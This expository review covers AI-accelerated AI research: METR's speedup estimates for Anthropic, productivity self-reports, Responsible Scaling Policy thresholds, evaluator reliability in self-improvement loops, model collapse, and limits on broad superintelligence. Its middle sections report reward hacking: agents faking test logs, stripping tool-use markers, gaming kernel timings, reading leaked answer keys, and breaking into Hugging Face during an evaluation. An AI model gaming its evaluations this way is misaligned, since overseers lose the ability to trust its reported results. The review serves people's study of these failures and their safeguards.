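A developer can raise its benchmark scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests. If Anthropic did more of this after October 2025, AECI would overstate the acceleration in its models' ability. METR's comparison with other developers gives no clear evidence that it did, since one of the two explanations for the result is that Anthropic tunes less for benchmarks than its rivals do. But AECI mostly covers tasks that reinforcement learning improves most easily, and many of its benchmarks are nearly saturated, so few tasks are hard enough to distinguish the newest models.

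Well-informed people had expected less. Greenblatt predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic's estimates rose quickly. Its April report on Mythos Preview put the speedup well below 2 times. About six weeks before METR published, the report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5, and a report on a Haiku model gave about 1.7. Including the newest internal models raised the figure to 1.9.

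Internal measurements should count for more than forecasts made without them. Still, METR's estimate of 1.4 with all developers included is only a little above Greenblatt's range, so a reader who has only the public evidence could reasonably estimate a figure below two. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 also shows how much the result depends on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

### What eight times as much code implies

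Code output gives a separate estimate of labor uplift. Anthropic reported that, compared with 2021 to 2024, its average contributor merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second.

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon paper, calculates what this implies for a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026). He presents the conclusion as his personal view and notes that others at METR disagree. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If coding and other work combine as labor and compute do in Greenblatt's formula, with an exponent of 0.5 each, researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

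One might expect the answer to depend heavily on how well extra code can substitute for other research work, but it hardly does:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to have made coding enormously faster, which frees up many hours for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out. They do so almost exactly when code output rises 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to the eightfold rise that Anthropic reported.

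The result is more sensitive to the code's value. If AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Applying that ratio to Anthropic cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. But most of Anthropic's increase came after AI was already writing the majority of the code, so Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of it.

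Researchers also write things they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency in a project and redoing all of a study's statistics for one sanity check. In the other direction, AI surely helps with some work besides coding, and if it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

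This is far below Cotra's 10, although it describes the spring rather than October. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 1.77 times as fast if experiment compute stays on its earlier trend. If software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's lower estimate. Kwa's figure is compatible with a true doubling only if AI's help grew very quickly over the summer, if it extended far beyond coding, or if Anthropic greatly expanded its experiment compute, as Tadepalli suspects.

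### Why people misjudge their own speedup

The uplift of 12 that Cotra mentions comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

People can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 experiment, 16 open-source developers worked on tasks that were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved a lot since then, and some of those developers had little practice with the tools, so the slowdown is almost no evidence of how AI affects work at Anthropic in 2026. The error of roughly 40 percentage points is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. A new randomized trial would help, but it would be hard to run because many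 developers no longer want to work without AI.

A larger problem is that people tend to report how much faster they work, when the gain in value is more useful to know. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two weeks, but without AI they would have skipped it and lost very little. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about both speed and value between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

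Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier experiment. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

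Anthropic's formal surveys have had similar weaknesses. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". The company's March poll was larger, covering 130 staff, and gave the median of 4. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

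METR recommends asking managers about the value their teams produce, instead of asking individuals how fast they feel they are working. For now, the rise from 4 to 12 is decent evidence that staff find the newer models much more useful, but neither number is suitable for a calculation like Cotra's.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures that the company ties to its models' capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra describes it, two things must be true:

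- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR's estimate is hard to compare directly with the policy's threshold because the two use different baselines. METR's is an average over 19 months, while the policy's is the fastest sustained rate, so a slow stretch in those months would raise METR's ratio without bringing the company closer to the threshold. Tadepalli's argument bears on the second condition, because if extra experiment compute supplied over a third of the acceleration, AI's direct contribution falls well short of a doubling. However, the phrase "plausibly due to" leaves the company plenty of room for judgment.

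In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate slightly under a factor of two. Anthropic suspected that this was too high, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

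In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The interval around the main estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, so no publicly available measurement could determine whether the company was above or below two.

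Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. In its amended S-1, dated November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall pace rather than on what it had seen from current models. The policy allows either basis, and a warning is more useful before the acceleration than after it. But relying on expectations leaves outsiders with even less to check, because Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the details it redacted from METR's assessment.

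## When a system cannot tell whether a change is an improvement

METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and still could not say precisely how fast its models were improving. A self-improvement loop has to evaluate every proposed change, usually within hours and often with nobody checking the result. If the evaluation is consistently wrong in some way, the loop accumulates changes that score well because of the error, and faster agents speed up that accumulation.

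*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated software on a five-point scale and a second rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. In one attempt, the second model replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The first model then produced text that the harness could not read, so the harness recorded a default score of 3 every time. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop selected the ruined instructions as the best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

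### From proof checkers to a model's own opinion

In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how reliable they are in a loop. The table lists the most reliable first.

| Evaluator | How it scores a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or type system | Verifies each step against formal rules | Works only for claims that people can state formally |
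| Tests, compilers and benchmarks | Run the result and see what happens | Faulty work can still pass |
| Trained reward model, or a language model as judge | Predicts whether a person would approve | Has blind spots that training can exploit |
| The model's own confidence or consistency | Compares the model's outputs with one another | Confident mistakes score well |

Weaker evaluators can score more kinds of work. A language model can judge almost anything, including essays, which a proof checker can't score. In one well-known comparison, such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. But when a loop optimizes hard for such a judge's score, true quality rises with the score at first, then falls while the score keeps rising.

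In their survey, Chen and colleagues find that systems have shown the strongest self-improvement where their evaluators are strongest. AlphaEvolve, for example, relies on programs that check and time its code, and nearly all newer self-critique methods add some outside check. They describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The pattern may also be partly circular, because a good evaluator makes it easier to show that a system has improved.

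The Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues cite, tested the bottom of the ranking. Models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but it rose again after a single outside check in the third round. The models were mostly rewording what they had already written, although in other cases smaller revisions can be a good sign, because a finished draft needs fewer changes.

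Even a proof checker will approve a correct proof of a pointless theorem, so perfect checking doesn't remove the need for research judgment.

### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers a closed system, which receives no new information from outside. An outside observer judges how well the system performs but cannot pass the verdict back in, so the system has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that it can still master any ability if it meets three conditions:

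- **Feedback:** the stand-in gives enough information and agrees with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** the system's experience includes enough of everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the system has enough capacity, memory and computing power to learn from that experience.

Without aligned feedback, the system keeps changing but drifts away from the observer's goal. It can learn to correct behavior that the feedback marks as wrong, but not errors in the feedback itself. If the feedback is aligned but rare, noisy or late, the system may learn too little in the time available.

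Even with good feedback, a system with narrow experience may never try the behavior that would have earned a high score. For instance, a coding agent that sets itself only short exercises gets no reward for learning to manage a large project. A system can also lose skills it no longer practices.

A system with too little capacity levels off even when its feedback and experience are good. Schaul treats this as a temporary problem because computing power keeps growing. That seems optimistic for AI research, where experiments may take up chips faster than companies can add them.

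Schaul's example is a system that writes mathematical proofs and earns a point whenever a proof checker accepts a new one. The observer cares only about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had when Schaul wrote. Over time, the system might prove enough useful smaller results to prove the hypothesis. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, but judges that none of the usual ways of training language models gives good enough feedback for a closed system. Human preferences are aligned but come from outside the system. A reward model trained on them can run inside it, but the system can learn to exploit the reward model.

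AI developers can consult people and collect new data, so their systems aren't closed. Schaul's conditions therefore matter most for full RSI, where people would do neither.

### A judge that shares the model's mistakes

In self-rewarding training, a model answers questions and then judges its own answers without seeing the correct ones. One error can reinforce itself like this:

1. The model gives several answers, including some that are wrong but plausible.
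2. The same model, acting as judge, approves some of the wrong ones.
3. Training makes answers like the approved ones more likely.
4. The judge approves more of the next batch, so the score rises even if no more of the answers are correct.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model with four billion weights on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that a judge approved. After two rounds of training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers the judge approved rose from 65% to 91%. The approval rate didn't inflate when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, so the judge was the cause.

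The gap between approval and accuracy follows a simple formula:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Here a is the model's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap is at most 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. A judge can overrate a model with 20% accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, but a model with 90% accuracy by only up to 10.

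Accuracy was so low because Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. With normal reasoning, accuracy started between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The headline result is an extreme case, but a self-improving system has to work on problems it often gets wrong, where the gap can be large. On recent programming problems, a small model that could reason freely was right 30% of the time, and its judge overrated it by 28 points before any training.

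Adding judges helped little. Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, and they still approved 55% of the wrong answers the training produced. When Zhou trained the model against the whole panel, the share of wrong answers that all three approved rose from 41% to 73%.

The judge still approved 72% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the model's. This remedy depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. This judge could solve 93% of the problems when it reasoned, but the same procedure made a weaker judge's results worse on the programming problems. The procedure helps much less with research that is beyond the judge's ability.

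### Loss of variety

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained repeatedly on text from earlier models lose coverage of the rare parts of the original data and eventually degenerate. Researchers call this model collapse.

Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each new model trains only on 2,000 documents from the previous one. Even if the previous model produces the fact at that rate, there is a 14% chance that all 2,000 documents will omit it. The next model then can't learn the fact or pass it on. Common facts almost never disappear this way, so the text can stay fluent for a while as its variety shrinks. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other errors that build up alongside this sampling error. A model may be unable to represent the data fully,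 and training may fail to find the best version of the model.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most of the earlier studies discarded the old data in every round, which developers rarely do. They trained series of small language models on children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Errors on unseen stories rose from round to round when each model's output replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

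They also worked out the mathematics for a much simpler linear model. The table shows its error as a multiple of the first model's error, and the last row gives an upper limit.

| Training data | Error added in round i | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same amount each round | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, more each round | 1/i | 2.9 | 5.2 |
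| Original data plus all output so far | 1/i² | 1.5 | 1.6 |

If the original data are kept, the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data, so its errors add less to the total.

This reply is convincing about the worst form of collapse, but it doesn't show that a model can keep improving on its own output. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces, keeping the original photographs slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites later work arguing that keeping old data only delays collapse, and that new real data may be necessary in every round. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on the growing mixture ends up worse than one trained on real data alone.

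Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit, and a model can meet that standard without improving.

Generated data is more useful when a good evaluator filters it. If a test suite rejects faulty programs, the ones that pass carry information that the model's unfiltered output did not. But filtering doesn't guarantee variety. Chen and colleagues report that models that set their own practice problems tend to settle on the narrow range that earns rewards. The survey concludes that purely closed loops get worse, but that practical systems don't have to be closed. Nobody has established how much outside information a system needs to avoid getting worse.

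### Gaming the score

A system games its evaluator, or "reward hacks", when it raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An early example comes from EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It invented rules of thumb and rated each one by what it helped to discover. Lenat reported in 1983 that one new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Rules could edit EURISKO's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat had to stop them from editing a small part of the program.

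Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a similar problem, in which an agent wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later proceeded as if its changes had passed the tests.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to fix this in a separate run that rewarded agents for not faking tool use. The harness added markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and a detector looked for copies of those markers in the model's ordinary text. Over 150 rounds, the best honest agent scored 1.67 out of 2. A different agent scored a perfect 2 after two modifications by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, which made cheating less common but didn't prevent it.

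The results from AIDE² are more encouraging. Srikanth and colleagues had its agents write fast kernels, timed the kernels in isolation, and then put them into full training programs to see whether the speedup remained. Across 38 combinations of kernel and program, the starting agent gamed the timing test in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32%, and the agent built by Weco's staff in 39%. The loop had never used kernel tasks or selected for less gaming. But the drop from the starting agent to the final one amounts to only about nine cases, and the researchers could not tell which rewrites had caused it.

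The final AIDE² agent also patched one task's scoring script, which had failed every test case whenever a single case failed. The repair was useful, but an agent that can fix its own evaluation may also be able to weaken it.

Gaming could get worse as agents become more capable. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more effectively, and true performance dropped sharply beyond a certain level of ability. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

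### How unnoticed errors build up

A loop can also do lasting damage without any cheating. In one of Wahi's loops for reviewing contracts, a data error labeled a contract as acceptable even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the evaluator counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at reviewing contracts.

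Suppose each accepted change has an independent 2% chance of doing lasting harm that the evaluator misses. The chance that two changes are both harmless is 0.98², or about 96%. The chance that fifty changes are all harmless is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so at least one is probably harmful.

| Harmful share of accepted changes | Chance of none in 10 | Chance of none in 50 | Chance of none in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
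| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | almost zero |

The share of accepted changes that are harmful can rise even if the evaluator doesn't get worse. For example, an evaluator might receive 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are improvements, 100 are harmful and the rest do nothing. If it accepts 90% of the improvements, 2% of the harmful changes and none of the others, it accepts 90 good changes and two bad ones. If improvements later become harder to find, so that only 20 of the 1,000 proposals are good and 100 are still harmful, it accepts 18 good changes and two bad ones. The harmful share rises from about 2% to 10%.

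One bad change doesn't have to stop progress. If 49 changes each make a system 1% better and one makes it 5% worse, the system ends up about 55% better, compared with 64% after 50 good changes. But if the bad change removes a safeguard, gains elsewhere don't replace that safeguard.

Errors in the evaluator or the selection rule are also more serious, since they affect every later decision. A lucky score can have a similar effect in AIDE². Srikanth and colleagues warn that later rounds edit any falsely accepted rewrite, so one noisy comparison can misdirect the rest of the search. Real improvements may then lose to the accepted rewrite's inflated score.

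### What the remedies cost

Hidden tests are the most obvious remedy, provided that agents cannot see the answers. Some of Wahi's agents passed all 47 cases in a contract benchmark by reading answer files left over from earlier runs. In a sealed sandbox, the same system passed 68%. Wahi noticed the leak because one case had a faulty answer key. An agent could pass that case only by reporting an ordinary period as a serious violation, which no agent would do without seeing the key.

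Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose. This takes very few resources, but the cases only expose agents that have seen the answers. They wouldn't have caught another of Wahi's optimizers, which raised a score for reasoning from 23% to 80% by filling the agent's explanations with terms that the judge scored highly.

Tests hidden from the optimizer can catch more false improvements, if there are enough of them. In Wahi's largest benchmark, scores rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones, which is decent evidence of real improvement. Most of the other benchmarks had only four to eight hidden cases, so a single case could move the score by 12 to 25 points. Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use, because each decision to keep or reject a change reveals a little about them.

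Repeating tests reduces the effect of luck, but it is slow. Halving the random error takes four times as many runs. AIDE² took eight days for 99 proposals, so four times as much testing on the same chips could take about a month. Using more chips would avoid the delay but leave less compute for other experiments. Repeating a whole run is harder still, since one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000.

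A separate evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the system it scores. Zhou's panel shows that even a model from a different developer may make too many of the same mistakes. Having the judge solve each problem first was far more effective, but it takes longer. In one of Zhou's experiments, a judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, compared with 256 for one that did not.

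Wahi divides the work further. One model diagnoses failures, another proposes changes and a third reviews them, but none of them can apply a change. Simple programmed checks can overrule the reviewer, and the loop reruns the tests and reverses any change that lowers the score. In about fifty rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a score from 89% to 33%. Each rejection can lead to up to three more attempts, so the safeguards slow the loop most when proposals are poor.

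Human audits caught both Wahi's ruined rubric and the missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but people don't work faster when the agents do. If a careful audit takes four hours, auditing the seven changes that AIDE² accepted in eight days takes 28 hours, which one person can do in a working week. A loop that accepted seven changes a day would need three or four full-time auditors. One person could audit a random tenth of those changes, but any particular harmful change would then have a 90% chance of not being audited.

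Audits may also take longer as systems rewrite more of themselves. Srikanth and colleagues say their evolved agents are hard to interpret, and the researchers don't know which parts improve performance and which are leftovers. A developer with few auditors would do best to have them examine every change that affects the tests, the evaluator or the selection rule, and only a sample of the other changes.

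## Whether faster AI research leads to broad superhuman ability

A loop with reliable evaluators and plenty of computing power might still produce systems that excel only at what the evaluators can score. Superintelligence also requires outstanding ability in fields where results take years or experts disagree about what success is. The argument that self-improvement will get there has four premises:

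1. The loop makes AI better at AI research.
2. Better AI research yields methods that work in every field.
3. Developers, or the AI systems themselves, can obtain the data and feedback those fields need.
4. Progress doesn't hit a ceiling first.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a 41% chance. The chance of superintelligence could still be higher, because people might also reach it through slower research.

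Earlier versions of the argument focused mostly on the first two premises. In response to the objection that robotics and laboratory biology are hard to automate, Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* points out that AI researchers need neither, since they can do their whole job on a computer. That is a good reason to expect automated AI research before automated biology, but it doesn't explain how the resulting systems would become good at biology.

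### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

The most striking recent evidence for the first premise comes from mathematics. In 2024, models could solve almost no problems in a high school contest, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) concludes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within months.

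Patel quotes Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. AI developers mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and will happily use one that nobody understands. Even the Transformer may not have required a great leap. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already noticed the advantages of attention, its central mechanism.

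AI developers are delegating more of their work to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. These figures measure delegation and spending, but they don't show whether researchers are making more discoveries.

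*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It cites a test in which agents were given the research questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. Expert reviewers firmly rejected what the agents wrote. According to Salvaggio, the agents could set up experiments but made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. Salvaggio also doubts that using many agents would fix this, because they are copies of the same trained model and tend to converge on the same ideas.

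That test is stricter than the first premise requires. A developer can gain a lot from agents that only improve training recipes, where a bad idea produces a bad score. The premise is therefore well supported for research with a measurable target and poorly supported for other research. Even in mathematics, output can increase without progress. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a future in which AI is robustly superhuman at mathematics but progress in the field stalls. Litt, a mathematician, presents this as a scenario to avoid, not a prediction.

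### Whether new methods work in every field

The history of the field favors the second premise. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting all kinds of text and generating images. Developers first built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to do school mathematics and simple coding. People now use them in many other fields. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) adds that GPT-6 can't do a video editor's job but does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. Patel expects automated research to make a similar amount of progress in a single year, which would broaden AI's abilities as a by-product.

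Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to define progress, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a metric that models can't game. Patel responds with several general measures, including prediction error on unseen text, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

*From AGI to ASI*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses almost the same experiment to make the opposite point. It argues that a current model trained on pre-Newtonian knowledge would almost certainly fail, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Models learn from concepts that people have already extracted from the world, so they may be able to recombine those concepts very quickly but not form new ones from raw observation. The paper calls this possible limit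 the abstraction barrier. If it exists, better training methods would spread human expertise faster without going far beyond it.

The experiment would be hard to interpret, however, because a model that failed could still be ahead of every human scientist. No individual raised on the knowledge of 1690 would have derived general relativity either, since it took many people more than two centuries. The recent proofs also show that recombining known ideas can solve problems that experts had worked on for decades without success.

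Simple questions give better evidence about transfer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. Each group of four related prompts is based on one that at least one of five models had gotten wrong in four tries.

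The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%. A small error rate can produce a drop of this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The lapses still matter for a system meant to run a long project alone.

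Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. This is direct evidence that a method can bring huge gains in one area and small ones in another. The same generation of AI produced a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, so skill at proofs doesn't ensure reliable visual perception.

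The visual weakness may not last. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, shows consistent weaknesses across models. But *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly, and only two of these were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models. All eleven solved 261. Most of the rest were solved by some models and missed by others, which looks more like patchy training than a limit of current methods. On 18 other questions, all eleven models were right while at most half of the participants were.

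### An infinite score without general ability

Uneven transfer also means that the shape of a graph of AI progress can depend on which measure of ability it plots. In the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, Ord shows that one measure can grow to infinity while a broader measure stays finite.

Suppose engineers measure a system by the average number of tasks it attempts per failure. The figure is 10 at 90% reliability, 100 at 99%, 1,000 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%. A graph of this measure could shoot upward toward a vertical line even though the success rate rose only from 90% to 100%. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the first equations gave an infinite result that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

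METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks an agent completes per failure. An agent with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer tasks in the benchmark, however long they were. It could still lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience. It might need thousands of examples where a person needs three, or never have an original idea. Another system might also solve much harder computer tasks with much less computing power, and an infinite horizon would not measure that difference.

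Ord extends the point to effective compute, arguing that even with unlimited amounts of it, current methods might level off in fields that have no clean way to rate an answer. Software efficiency could then rise through a full intelligence explosion while AI remained worse than people in some fields.

Averages across many fields have a related weakness, because broad superhuman ability depends on the worst scores as well as the average. A system that scores 95 in nine fields and 20 in the tenth averages 87.5, which could easily be higher than any person's average. But if the tenth field is judging whether a research program is worth pursuing, the system still needs people for that.

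### Where practice comes from

The third premise, that AI can get the data and feedback each field needs, is the most likely to fail, at least on the timescale of a rapid explosion. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most things. In most cases, nobody has recorded it. The essay concludes that general superintelligence will depend on slow and expensive deployment in the real world, and credits a version of this view to Patel, who has written about the need for a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

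*From AGI to ASI* lists several sources of more data, including simulations, agents that learn by interacting with one another, and ordinary use by millions or billions of people. A developer can also run a model for a long time on hard questions, then train the next model on its best answers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learned chess and Go roughly this way. With a good simulator, developers can generate more training data by adding chips.

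Patel makes a different argument, based on a study of pretraining datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, neither of which requires expertise outside machine learning, so automated researchers could presumably make the same kind of improvement. But filtering selects from what people have already written, so it can't add experience that nobody wrote down.

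Robotics shows what happens when practice has to take place in the world. Luo and colleagues compare physical learning with the digital loops that rewrite code:

| Condition | Digital system | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | Tests and scores | Sensors, people or learned detectors, all of which can miss things |
| Cost of a trial | Computing power | Computing power plus robot time, supervision and wear |
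| Undoing a mistake | Often restore a saved copy | Restore the software, but damage may remain |
| Starting again | Launch a new process | Someone or something may have to put the objects back |

Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes in two days, spending five minutes on each. Suppose a robot needs 100 grasps to judge one change, and each grasp takes a minute including the reset. One robot would need about 49 days of nonstop work to test 700 changes. Fifty robots could finish in a day, but they would need maintenance and would gradually drift out of calibration. More practice also doesn't guarantee much improvement. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which data that robots collected on their own often brought modest gains that leveled off or reversed.

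These delays limit how fast the loop's AI systems can acquire physical skills, and they slow any attempt to improve the hardware the loop runs on. They don't directly slow a loop that only improves software.

### Learning to run a clinical trial or negotiate

Suppose an AI is far better than any person at software and mathematics, and must now become superhuman at running clinical trials. It could read every published protocol, result and regulatory decision. It could also simulate millions of trial designs and score each one, because in a simulation it knows whether the drug works. It would quickly be able to do much of a statistician's job.

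But the simulations would depend on what people already know about the body. Predicting an unexpected side effect of a new drug requires knowledge of biology that may not be in any dataset. The AI would also need to learn why patients drop out, which hospitals recruit slowly and how staff make mistakes, and much of that isn't in old records.

An AI that needed the results of a clinical trial would have to wait for them. Suppose a drug reduces the share of patients who have a heart attack within two years from 10% to 8%. A standard trial needs about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the AI finds a better drug that reduces the share to 5%, the trial needs only about 430 in each group. That saves a lot of money and recruitment, but the trial still has to follow each patient for two years.

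Kapoor and colleagues argue that analysis should not stop at identifying such a bottleneck. They ask what prevents regulators from accepting more testing on computers, and how institutions could change. An AI might help by finding an early blood marker that predicts heart attacks, but researchers would still need long-term results from patients to confirm that drugs that improve the marker also prevent heart attacks.

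An AI learning to negotiate faces different obstacles. It could study plenty of books, contracts and court records, and bargain with copies of itself in invented deals where the true value to each side is known. But copies share habits, and a tactic that works on a copy might offend a person. The records also usually leave out what matters most, such as the worst offer the other side would have accepted.

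Real practice is easier to get in negotiation than in medicine. A company could let an AI handle thousands of small purchases at once and see results within days. Peace treaties and large mergers are much rarer. Each one differs from the last, and nobody finds out what a better negotiator would have achieved. An AI could plausibly become superhuman at routine bargaining within months, but its skill at treaties would depend on how well lessons from routine deals carry over.

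An AI can be better than any human at running clinical trials even if every trial takes two years. Slow biology limits how fast the AI makes discoveries and learns from them, but it could surpass the best people before it has learned everything. The best human trial designers have seen only a few dozen trials themselves, so it matters a great deal how much the AI learns from each one.

### Whether AI could learn from much less data

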